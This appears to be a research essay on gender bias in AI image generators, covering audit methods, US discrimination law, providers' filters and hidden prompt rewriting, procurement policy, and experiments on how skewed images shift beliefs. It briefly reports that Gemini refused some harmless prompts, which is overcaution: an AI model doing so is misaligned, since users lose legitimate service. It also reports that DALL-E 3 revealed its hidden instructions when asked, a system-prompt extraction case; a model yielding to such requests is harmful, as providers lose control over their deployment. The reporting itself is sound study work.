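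Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the occupation, and not gender alone, creates the gap in posture, because plain portraits don't have it. That comparison is informative about head position, but plain portraits can't show a gap in work tasks, since a figure without a job has no task to perform. Subtracting the gap in plain portraits from the gap in occupational portraits can also mislead. Bare shoulders are much more common among women in plain portraits (a gap of about 0.6), but the difference disappears when everyone wears work clothes. The subtraction then gives a role-specific gap of about −0.6, although the working women and men don't differ.

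### Comparing whole images

Some tests compare whole images instead of particular features. For *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) took about 73,000 neutral sentences, mostly picture captions such as "a person on the shore of lake", and wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each. They then generated pictures from all three versions of each sentence, using the same seed.

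In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the neutral pictures were on average closer to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones on every measure and every set of sentences. The differences were small. On one common measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the neutral pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.820 against the masculine ones and 0.805 against the feminine ones.

This result may partly reflect the number of men in the pictures, since neutral pictures will resemble masculine ones if most neutral prompts produce men. However, Wu and colleagues found the same similarity in the numerical encodings of the prompts, which are computed before any picture is generated.

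Wu and colleagues also compared the objects in the pictures. Objects mentioned in the prompt generally appeared at similar rates for women and men, but objects the generator added did not. Each object's score was its number of appearances with masculine prompts divided by its number with masculine and feminine prompts combined, so an object equally common with both scored 0.5. In one set of captions, baseball teams scored 0.91, children 0.31 and families 0.11. An extended version of the study, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), reports scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for suits and 0 to 0.03 for earrings.

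Embedding association tests also use similarity between images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, based theirs on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories such as "career" and "family". The version for image generators works as follows:

1. The auditor generates pictures from neutral prompts about two concepts, such as "a person focusing on career" and "a person focusing on family".
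2. The auditor generates male and female versions of each prompt.
3. Software converts every picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that it can calculate how similar two pictures are.
4. For each neutral picture, the auditor calculates its association with men, which is its average similarity to the male versions minus its average similarity to the female versions.
5. The auditor subtracts the average association for family from the average association for career.

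Suppose the neutral career pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 to the male career pictures and 0.76 to the female ones. Their association with men is the difference, 0.04. If the figures for family are 0.77 and 0.78, the association is −0.01. The test result is 0.04 − (−0.01) = 0.05, so career is more strongly associated with men than family is. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the associations gives an effect size, d. To check whether chance could explain the result, the auditor shuffles the pictures between the two concepts 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a larger difference.

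For Stable Diffusion 2.1, career was more strongly associated with men than family was (d = 0.64, p < 0.001), but science and the arts did not differ significantly (d = 0.19, p = 0.20). A small check with students casts doubt on that contrast, because the students saw a larger gap between science and the arts than between career and family. They linked 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the arts pictures with men, compared with 75% of the career pictures and 40% of the family pictures. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the software that compares the pictures may itself be biased.

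This test uses pictures from gendered prompts only as reference points for pictures from neutral prompts, so it doesn't measure how the generator draws women and men. A strong result for career might mean only that the neutral career pictures contain more men. In legal terms, that is closer to evidence of disparate impact than of disparate treatment.

### When the requested gender doesn't appear

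A generator can also fail to draw the gender the user requested. Prompt fidelity here means the share of pictures that show the requested gender, and the fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between requests for women and requests for men.

In the POSE audit, Gemini recognised the requested gender in 97.4% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and in all the pictures from the other three generators. In the sample from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Claude never assigned the opposite gender, but it labelled 13% of the requested women and 1% of the requested men unclear, so fidelity was 87% for women and 99% for men. An auditor would need human labellers to find out whether the generator or Claude caused this 12-point gap. Some failures are less ambiguous, such as when Qwen-Image drew men for every request for "a woman mover".

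Fidelity has a real denominator, unlike a count of women and men. If 100 users request a picture of a woman and 87 get one, the other 13 requests failed. The ratio of 0.87 to 0.99 is about 0.88, which would pass the four-fifths rule. However, the rates describe requests for pictures of women, which men also make.

Attempts to equalise poses can make images less faithful to the prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a method that makes layouts more alike by following a prompt for a single fixed gender in the early steps and the user's prompt afterwards. It removed 37% to 45% of the role-specific gap, but only 76% to 82% of the pictures showed the requested gender. An auditor who measured only poses could wrongly conclude that the method had succeeded.

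### Where the comparison with treatment fails

Paired prompts can show that changing the gender word changes the picture, but a disparate treatment claim requires a motive or an explicit sex-based rule as well as this kind of causation. Whether a model or its developer can have a motive is a separate question. Even apart from that question, a paired prompt differs from a case like *Bostock* in several ways.

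An employer can usually choose staff without considering sex, but an image generator has to consider gender when a user asks for a picture of a woman. The dispute is about what else in the picture the word "woman" should change.

Chakraborty and colleagues built a partial solution. Their method averages the generator's predictions for a man and a woman during the early steps, which settle the layout, and then follows the user's prompt. This removed 58% to 72% of the role-specific gap and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of the pictures. The share of women performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 points, depending on the generator, but part of the improvement came from showing men at work less often. The share of men performing a task fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, and the decline was statistically significant in two of the four generators.

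Nobody in the picture receives any treatment either. Sylvia Coleman was testing a landlord and had no plan to move, but the company still allegedly lied to her, and nobody can wrong a generated engineer in that way. A user could be wronged, but unless the product personalises its output, a woman and a man who type the same prompt have the same chance of getting any given picture. So an auditor who compares two prompts has not shown that the generator treats any two users differently because of their sex.

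The seed also holds less constant than it seems to, because it fixes only the starting noise and the prompt influences every step after that. In three of the POSE generators, the man's and woman's layouts reached about 80% of their final difference within the first 12% of the steps, and in PixArt-Σ within the first 25%, so the two pictures differ in more than gender.

Any change of wording might alter the layout, even one that has nothing to do with gender. Balestri's audit found that near-synonyms such as "someone" and "a human being" produced very different numbers of men. Repeating the test over many seeds removes random variation, but it can't separate the effect of gender from that of a particular word. Chakraborty and colleagues used only one prompt template. An auditor could add control pairs, such as "a woman" and "a lady", to see how much the pictures change when the gender stays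 the same.

The justices in *Bostock* also disagreed about what to hold constant. Justice Alito, in dissent, objected that Gorsuch's two employees differed in sexual orientation as well as sex. He added a man and a woman who are both attracted to women. An employer who objects to gay employees would fire the gay man and the lesbian and keep the other two, so Alito thought sexual orientation, not sex, explained the decisions. The majority answered that an employer can't apply such a policy without taking each employee's sex into account. Similarly, asking an image generator for a woman instead of a man also changes the clothing, age and posture in the picture. An auditor has to decide which of these changes follow from the request and which the generator should not have made.

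Finally, a difference in treatment has to be a disadvantage to count as disparate treatment. The *Bostock* majority took discriminating against someone to mean treating that person worse than others in a similar situation. Weinmann and colleagues cite research in which people judged unsmiling faces to be more dominant, which is a reason to worry about pictures that give women bigger smiles. But a hotel that wants a picture of a friendly receptionist might prefer the smile. Wu and colleagues designed their test to find differences whether or not anyone considers them a problem. They say that an association between women and dresses may be harmless, while one between women and kitchens might not be.

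### Differences that belong in the picture

Some differences between images of men and women are correct. In artistic gymnastics, men compete on the rings and women on the balance beam. If a generator draws a male gymnast on the rings and a female gymnast on the beam, a test that requires identical scenes will count the difference as bias, even though both images show the sport accurately.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research on language models has neglected such cases. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring differences between groups. One reason is that researchers can easily swap the group in a question and check whether the answer changes. They also don't have to decide when history or law gives a reason to distinguish between groups. US law, for example, requires men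 but not women to register for a possible military draft.

They divide tests into three types, according to what the question specifies:

- A descriptive test asks about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation.
- A normative test asks for a value judgement, such as whether an assumption about one group would do more harm than the same assumption about another.
- A correlation test looks for associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be.

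Paired prompts for image generators are usually correlation tests. The prompt "a woman working as an engineer" doesn't indicate whether the user wants a typical scene, an ideal one or a recruitment poster. Wang, Phan and colleagues think correlation tests are useful for finding things to investigate but too vague to show whether a model distinguishes between groups correctly.

They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups, and gave each of ten language models two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers with the right one. Contextual awareness is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total of correct and unwarranted distinctions.

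An auditor of image generators could use both scores. Suppose 100 paired prompts are about subjects like gymnastics, where women and men really do different things, and 100 are about subjects like engineering, where the scene should be the same. If the generator draws the right difference in 80 of the gymnastics pairs and adds an unwarranted one in 40 of the engineering pairs, its difference awareness is 80 / 100 = 0.8 and its contextual awareness is 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67. A generator that changed only the figure's body would pass every test for identical scenes, but its difference awareness would be zero.

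The language models often failed in this way. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, which scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually reduced difference awareness further. Some models that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented then answered that neither gender was overrepresented. These experiments involved text, but Wang, Phan and colleagues open their paper with a similar failure in images, when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse Nazis.

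Their argument doesn't justify the pattern in the POSE audit. Female engineers operate machines too, so no fact about engineering explains why the man works while the woman poses. But the argument does mean that an auditor needs a reason to expect the same picture of men and women before calling a difference unfair.

### Competing labels

Researchers don't agree on which legal term describes such evidence. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, studied cases in which a harmless prompt produces a harmful picture. Their data were 742 prompts and pictures from a public challenge to find failures in DALL-E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Of the harmless prompts whose pictures showed mostly women, 80% produced sexually explicit content, compared with 46% of those whose pictures showed mostly men. For violent content, the rates were 43%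 and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary use would probably produce much lower rates, because the participants were looking for failures.

Hao and colleagues call the gender gap a disparate impact. The label fits their evidence, which compares rates between groups and doesn't involve changing a gender word. But others would take the way generators depict women as a sign of differential treatment. The data can't settle the question, because software inferred the figures' gender from the finished pictures. The gap could arise because generators sexualise women whenever they draw them, or because the prompts that happened to produce women were already different. Paired prompts could separate these explanations.

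Wang, Phan and colleagues use "disparate treatment" for any case in which a model treats groups differently, including some they consider desirable. In law, the term refers to a type of discrimination, some of which is lawful, such as the rule about guard posts in *Dothard*.

Salinas and colleagues audited language models using names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white women or men. They argue that this kind of audit doesn't test for disparate treatment, because it measures the effect of a name and not of race or gender itself. Since names correlate strongly with both, differences in results between names may amount to disparate impact if nothing justifies them. They note that some legal scholars disagree.

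A human recruiter who throws away a résumé because the name suggests a Black woman is acting because of race and sex, which the recruiter inferred from the name. With software, it is harder to say whether a name stands in for a group or has associations of its own.

Paired prompts that use the words "woman" and "man" avoid this difficulty because they change the stated gender directly. By Salinas and colleagues' reasoning, they come closer to testing for disparate treatment than a name audit does. But if an auditor replaced "a woman working as an engineer" with "Emily working as an engineer" and got the same smiling portrait, the evidence would point towards disparate impact instead.

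## Where could intent lie in an image generator?

A paired-prompt audit can show that the word "woman" changes a picture, but not that anyone wanted the change or wrote a rule requiring it. It makes little sense to look for a motive in a model's parameters, but the people who build and run an image generator have motives. They make choices at several points, from collecting the training pictures to deciding which results a user may see, and some of those choices are explicitly about gender.

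### Rules, motives and knowledge

Three Supreme Court cases about sex help sort these choices. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made its female employees pay almost 15% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more. Nobody disputed the average, but the Court ruled against the department for charging women more because of their sex, even though many of them would not outlive the average man.

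The battery manufacturer Johnson Controls barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they had medical proof of infertility. Its reason was more sympathetic, because lead can harm a fetus. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court held that the absence of ill will doesn't make an explicit sex-based policy neutral. The company could defend its policy only under the narrow exception for jobs that require one sex, and the Court found that the exception didn't apply.

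*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that didn't mention sex but gave military veterans absolute priority for civil service jobs, when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam but ranked sixth for the job, behind five male veterans. The legislators must have known whom the law would favour, but the Court held that knowledge wasn't enough. Feeney had to show that they chose the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. She sued under the Constitution rather than Title VII, but the distinction is useful for thinking about intent in image generators.

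A provider that releases a generator knowing that it mostly draws men is in a similar position to Massachusetts. A provider whose hidden instructions mention gender is closer to Johnson Controls, however good its reasons. Neither comparison makes the provider liable, since no one has made a decision about a real person.

### Where choices enter

| Stage | Who chooses | What they may know | What an outside auditor can see |
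|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer picks the collection, but strangers made the pictures and captions | That the collection is skewed, and by how much if they measure it | The pictures, if the data set is public; otherwise only the generator's output |
| Data filters | The developer | How many pictures of women and men the filter removes, if they check | Usually nothing, unless the developer publishes a comparison |
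| Tuning | The developer, and any staff or contractors who supply examples or ratings | The goal of the tuning and the results of internal tests | The overall effect, if an untuned version is available |
| User's prompt | The user | What the picture is for | The whole prompt, if the auditor writes it |
| Prompt rewriting | The provider writes the instructions, and often a language model applies them | The exact wording of the instructions | Sometimes the rewritten prompt, but seldom the instructions |
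| Output filters | The provider | How often the filter blocks pictures of women and men, if they check | Refusals, but not the pictures behind them |

Intent is hardest to locate in the training data. A photographer who cast only men as surgeons may have done so deliberately, but a developer who collects the photographer's pictures along with hundreds of millions of others hasn't adopted that motive. At most, the developer knows that the collection as a whole shows too few women.

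Developers can make an explicit choice about gender when they tune a model without leaving a written rule in the finished product. When Runway retrained Stable Diffusion on deliberately varied pictures, its researchers chose the genders in the prompts, but someone who downloaded the retrained model would find only altered weights.

An output filter can affect women more than men even if its rule doesn't mention gender. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that early versions sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, and that the problem was particularly noticeable in pictures of women. OpenAI added a classifier that checks each finished picture. If the classifier detects sexual content, the system runs the prompt again and steers the new picture away from whatever triggered the detection. The same rule applies to everyone, but it probably replaces more pictures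 of women. An auditor who sees only the final pictures can't count the replacements.

When a user requests "a male doctor", the gender of the person in the image usually needs no further explanation, because the user chose it and the provider only complied. If the prompt doesn't specify a gender, any stage other than the prompt could have determined it. The best-documented cases are those in which the companies explained what they had done.

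### DALL-E 2 in 2022

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. It later described two interventions that affected gender, one in the training data and one in users' prompts.

The first began as an attempt to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. OpenAI reported that it trained classifiers to find such pictures and set them to discard harmless ones rather than risk keeping harmful ones. The classifiers removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of what they removed didn't break the company's content policy. To test the filters, the developers trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

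The developers then searched the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. They thought the data might show women more often in sexualised contexts and the classifiers might be biased. The overall loss was too small to explain the results for executives. If the captions had originally mentioned women and men equally often, these cuts would leave women with 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or about 48%, of the mentions. Either the filters removed far more from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model amplified a small change.

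Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to remove women. The filters applied a neutral standard with an unequal effect, which is the pattern of disparate impact. If the developers had kept the filters unchanged after measuring that effect, they would have accepted it knowingly, but they would not have intended it in *Feeney*'s sense.

They corrected the imbalance without using gender labels. They illustrated the method with a collection of pictures that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, but counting each dog picture twice during training restores the balance. To find the right weights for real data, they trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection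 got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

This method could undo only the damage the filters had done. The model trained on unfiltered data had also drawn mostly male executives, and the developers left that skew for later work.

The second intervention dealt with the remaining skew directly. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

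*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI was adding such terms to the end of some prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried a similar prompt and got a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

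Offert and Phan objected that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. They argued that the model's underlying associations remained, so a user who thought DALL-E 2 had learned to draw female firefighters was mistaken.

If either step resembles disparate treatment, it is the addition of hidden terms, which deliberately named women's gender to increase their number. The filter that had reduced the number of women was neutral, and its effect was accidental. The legal categories might lead an auditor to expect the opposite.

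### Gemini in 2024

Google had a similar goal when it added image generation of people to its Gemini app in February 2024. It switched the feature off about three weeks later, after users received historically absurd results. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

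According to Raghavan, Google intended variety but not the historical errors. He argued that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. Prompts are difficult when they determine a characteristic such as gender without stating it. "A pope" contains no gender word, but every pope has been a man, so a rule that checks only for gender words will treat the prompt like "a doctor".

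It is unclear from his account at which stage the choice was made, because "tuning" could mean retraining the model or changing the instructions around it. An auditor who wants to know whether an explicit rule existed needs this detail most and can't get it from the pictures alone.

OpenAI later tested for this kind of error. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often generated pictures had the expected attributes for prompts such as "the founding fathers". DALL-E 3 scored 92% and the newer GPT-4o image generator scored 97%. OpenAI also ran tests that reward variety for open prompts such as "a doctor". Using both is sensible, because a generator that never varied anything could score perfectly on the first test alone.

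### What later products disclose

OpenAI was unusually open about its choices in its account of DALL-E 3. It loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training pictures, partly because they had removed too many pictures of women. In an early user trial that followed, covering more than 100,000 requests, the people in the generated pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by changing ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts. It called the more diverse depictions a conscious choice and acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning or go against a user's preferences.

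OpenAI also published scores for how closely different set-ups matched the behaviour it wanted when adding details such as gender and race. It released a set-up that scored 64.0 rather than one with a second rewriting step that scored 77.1, because of speed, performance and user experience. Choosing a faster system despite its worse results isn't the same as choosing it because of them, though a critic could fairly say that the company knew of a better option.

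Outsiders could see part of this rewriting. The Decoder reported that DALL-E 3 would output its hidden instructions on request, and that these included an instruction to specify gender and race for people in professions. Programmers could also see the rewritten prompts, while people using the ordinary interface saw only the picture. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a German prompt about the politician Hannah Neumann speaking to a crowd, which was rewritten as an English prompt about "a blonde female politician".

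The 2025 addendum reported that men made up 79% of the individuals GPT-4o drew from underspecified prompts, compared with 86% for DALL-E 3. In the early DALL-E 3 trial, most of the people drawn were women, but that trial used real users' requests and an unfinished version of the system.

OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and found that for 54% of the prompts about individuals, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. If women and men were equally likely, a set of 20 pictures would all show the same gender about twice in a million attempts. The company said that it wanted more varied results and planned further training, but that the data didn't imply a single correct balance. It knew about the skew when it released the product, but *Feeney* distinguishes that kind of knowledge from intent.

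More recent documents contain less about gender. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its successor, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, report how well the products block sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures, but give no figures for women and men. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) rate picture quality and editing but don't report gender either. Both list data filtering among the safety measures without explaining what the filters remove, and refer readers to the underlying language models' cards for details of the training data.

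Some versions of Google's Imagen generator still let an auditor isolate the effect of prompt rewriting. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, several versions rewrite prompts by default, but a programmer can switch this off. If the original prompt is under 30 words, the system also returns the rewritten text. An auditor could therefore send "a photo of a doctor" hundreds of times each with rewriting on and off, compare the number of women, and search the rewritten prompts for gender words. This would show whether rewriting changed the result, but not why. Google describes the feature as a way to add detail and improve quality, so any gender words might come from the language model's own associations rather than an instruction about diversity.

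### Correcting a skew by naming gender

The choice OpenAI faced with DALL-E 2 is familiar from research on automated decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) studied methods that try to equalise results by using a protected trait during training but not when making decisions. These methods are meant to avoid both unequal results and an explicit rule based on the trait.

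Lipton and colleagues built an artificial hiring example in which employers had hired on work experience alone, and women had, on average, less experience and longer hair. An algorithm trained to equalise hiring without data on applicants' sex learned to favour long hair. This helped some long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, although hair had nothing to do with the job. The researchers showed that using the protected trait openly, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, equalises results with less loss of accuracy. Their argument is about efficiency and side effects, and doesn't establish that such thresholds are lawful.

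An image generator could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a provider refuses to add the word "woman" to any prompt but wants its generator to show more women as engineers. It could add "with long hair" to half the prompts. The generator would then show more women, but mainly women who fit a stereotype, along with some long-haired men. Adding "female" to half the prompts would be more honest and would not specify hair length.

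A provider can't always avoid an explicit gender instruction by adjusting the training data. OpenAI's reweighting needed no gender labels because it was restoring the balance of the original data. A provider that wants a different balance has to decide which pictures should become more common, and if its target is a share of women, it will have to consider gender at some point in that decision.

Employment law is strictest on this point. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had thrown out its firefighters' promotion exams after seeing that the results would leave no Black candidate eligible for the immediate vacancies. The Supreme Court treated this as a decision based on race and held that the city's fear of disparate-impact liability wasn't well enough founded to justify it. But the Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a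 fair opportunity. By a loose analogy, checking a data filter for its effect on women belongs to the design stage, while adding "female" to individual requests is closer to changing the results.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) went further on race, ruling against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Mucher and colleagues quote the Court's description of racial balancing as "patently unconstitutional". That description would also apply to an admissions office that adjusted its classes to match census shares. The decision can't simply be extended to gender, because courts apply a somewhat less demanding constitutional test to sex-based rules than to racial ones.

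Marlean Ames, the plaintiff in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, was a heterosexual woman who lost a promotion to a lesbian and was then demoted and replaced by a gay man. Under the ruling, a man who loses a job to a rule favouring women can sue on the same terms as a woman in the opposite position.

The EEOC, which has also turned against disparate-impact claims, moved in the same direction at the end of June 2026, when it withdrew its 1979 guidelines on when employers could voluntarily take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance. HR Dive (2026) reported that the agency considered them inconsistent with Title VII and recent Supreme Court rulings. Employers can no longer defend new decisions by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*.

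The withdrawal didn't make every such plan unlawful. Venable points out that *United Steelworkers v. Weber*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a temporary plan reserving half the places in a training programme for Black workers, remains in force. Still, an employer that set its screening software to fill half of every shortlist with women would now be taking a serious legal risk.

### Whether fictional people change the answer

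A provider can reply that the same instruction is harmless in an image generator, because no man loses anything when it draws a firefighter as a woman. In contrast, particular firefighters lost a chance of promotion when New Haven discarded its exams, and a university place given to one applicant isn't available to another.

This reply is convincing as far as the figures are concerned. Under *Ricci* and *Ames*, a hidden instruction to draw more women isn't employment discrimination against men. But the reply applies equally to the skew the instruction was meant to correct. Drawing 83 men among 100 teachers takes no teaching job from women, just as drawing a female firefighter takes nothing from men. Someone who defends prompt rewriting on the ground that it allocates nothing can't then call the original skew a disparate impact in the legal sense. The skew and the rewriting could both still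 do representational harm, but showing that requires a separate argument about how the pictures affect women's or men's standing.

The reply also leaves out the user. A history teacher who asks for a medieval pope and gets a woman has received worse service, although nobody discriminated against the teacher. The reply also fails when the figure represents a real person, as in a police sketch. There, the instruction that diversified the firefighters could affect who gets investigated.

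### The executive order on "woke AI"

The federal government has treated the deliberate correction as the main problem. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its definition of diversity, equity and inclusion in AI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order names no company, but the description fits Gemini.

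The order attributes those pictures to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Raghavan gave a narrower explanation, that a policy suited to some prompts had also affected prompts where it didn't belong. On his account, Google could fix the problem by making the system recognise the exceptions, and could still show a range of football players.

Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful and historically accurate answers to factual questions. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The second principle depends on intent, as disparate treatment does. A hidden instruction to add women might violate it. A male skew that the model learned from its training data probably wouldn't, because nobody encoded it on purpose.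 The skew probably wouldn't violate the truth-seeking principle either, because "a photo of a teacher" isn't a factual question.

Although the order opens by discussing pictures, its binding rules cover models that generate natural-language responses. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements the order, asks agencies to apply its guidance to image tools only "where practicable". Language models and image tools are becoming harder to separate. GPT-4o produces both text and pictures with one model, so it seems to meet the order's definition of a language model, but the memo lists "multimodal generation" among the other kinds of AI.

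Under the memo, agencies must obtain at least four things from language model vendors: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the hidden instructions, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires two years after publication unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

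Other agencies followed in the autumn of 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had proposed contract language that included "unbiased AI principles". These were among the points that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some changes in response to comments and issued its rules on 1 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month the Pentagon sent guidance on the two principles to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

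An agency that applied the memo to an image generator could therefore request the rewriting instructions and filter descriptions that outside auditors usually lack. It could then check them for a rule about gender rather than infer one from the pictures.

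## Do skewed images lead to unequal opportunities?

A provider's hidden instructions may explain why its generator draws mostly men, but they can't show whether any woman loses a job because of it. For that to happen, people have to see the skewed images, the images have to change what those people believe about women or men, and the changed beliefs have to affect a decision about a real person. Only the last step is allocative, and Luna and colleagues list it separately as "downstream allocative impact". The decision also has to go against one sex more than the other, because a recruiter who became harsher towards everyone would not be favouring men.

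Auditors sometimes assume that skewed images lead to unequal opportunities without testing whether they do. *Seeing Is Believing?*, an audit of AI-generated pictures of specialist doctors, found that the gender split in the pictures differed starkly from the split among UK specialist trainees. It warned that such pictures could give future doctors subtle messages about which careers suit them. The warning is reasonable, but counting the women and men in pictures doesn't show whether the pictures affect anyone's career.

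Even the first step, from what a generator produces to what people see, is hard to measure. An audit counts every image a generator returns, but a user might discard nine and publish the tenth. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing what participants see.

### From images to beliefs

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager. White men made up 85% of the results, although men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

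White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the group that saw generated images and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in a control group that saw abstract patterns. The two groups' changes differed by 0.46 standard deviations. Women's share, calculated by adding up the published figures, fell from 46.3% to 41.6% in the first group and rose from 50.8% to 52.2% in the control group.

A follow-up experiment replicated the main result. However, participants knew they were looking at AI pictures of financial managers and then immediately answered a question about financial managers, so some may simply have been reporting what they had just seen.

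*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with Google's image search. The study first compared the search results with US employment data. Across the 685 occupations it could match, men's average share was about 57.5% in the images and 54% in the workforce.

The experiment used a nationally representative US sample, and 423 people completed it. Some participants looked up 22 occupations in either Google Images or Google News and uploaded one picture or text for each. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The main outcome was the rating's distance from zero, which measured the strength of the association regardless of gender.

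The people who had searched for images gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than either other group did. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. The uploaded images were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts, so the gap in participants' beliefs was only about a seventh of the gap in the material they had found.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how strongly they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group, and the difference was still significant three days later. But the image group didn't differ significantly from the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive, because the scores were less stable across their studies than the explicit ratings and because researchers dispute the test's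 reliability.

*Representativeness and face-ism* describes an earlier experiment in which Kay and colleagues found that image search results could shift people's estimates of the gender split in an occupation by about 7%.

The largest set of experiments on generated images found no such effect from stereotypical pictures. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with a total of 1,881 US participants, whom they told that the task was to evaluate a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each, all made in advance with Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve prompts named occupations, six stereotypically male (such as physicist) and six stereotypically female (such as nurse). A baseline group saw only pictures of objects, such as books and phones.

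Everyone then took an implicit test of how strongly they associated brilliance with men rather than women. Higher scores mean a stronger association with men.

| Pictures shown for each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (objects only) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None (test only) | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three match it, one chosen at random | 0.15 | – | – |
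| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

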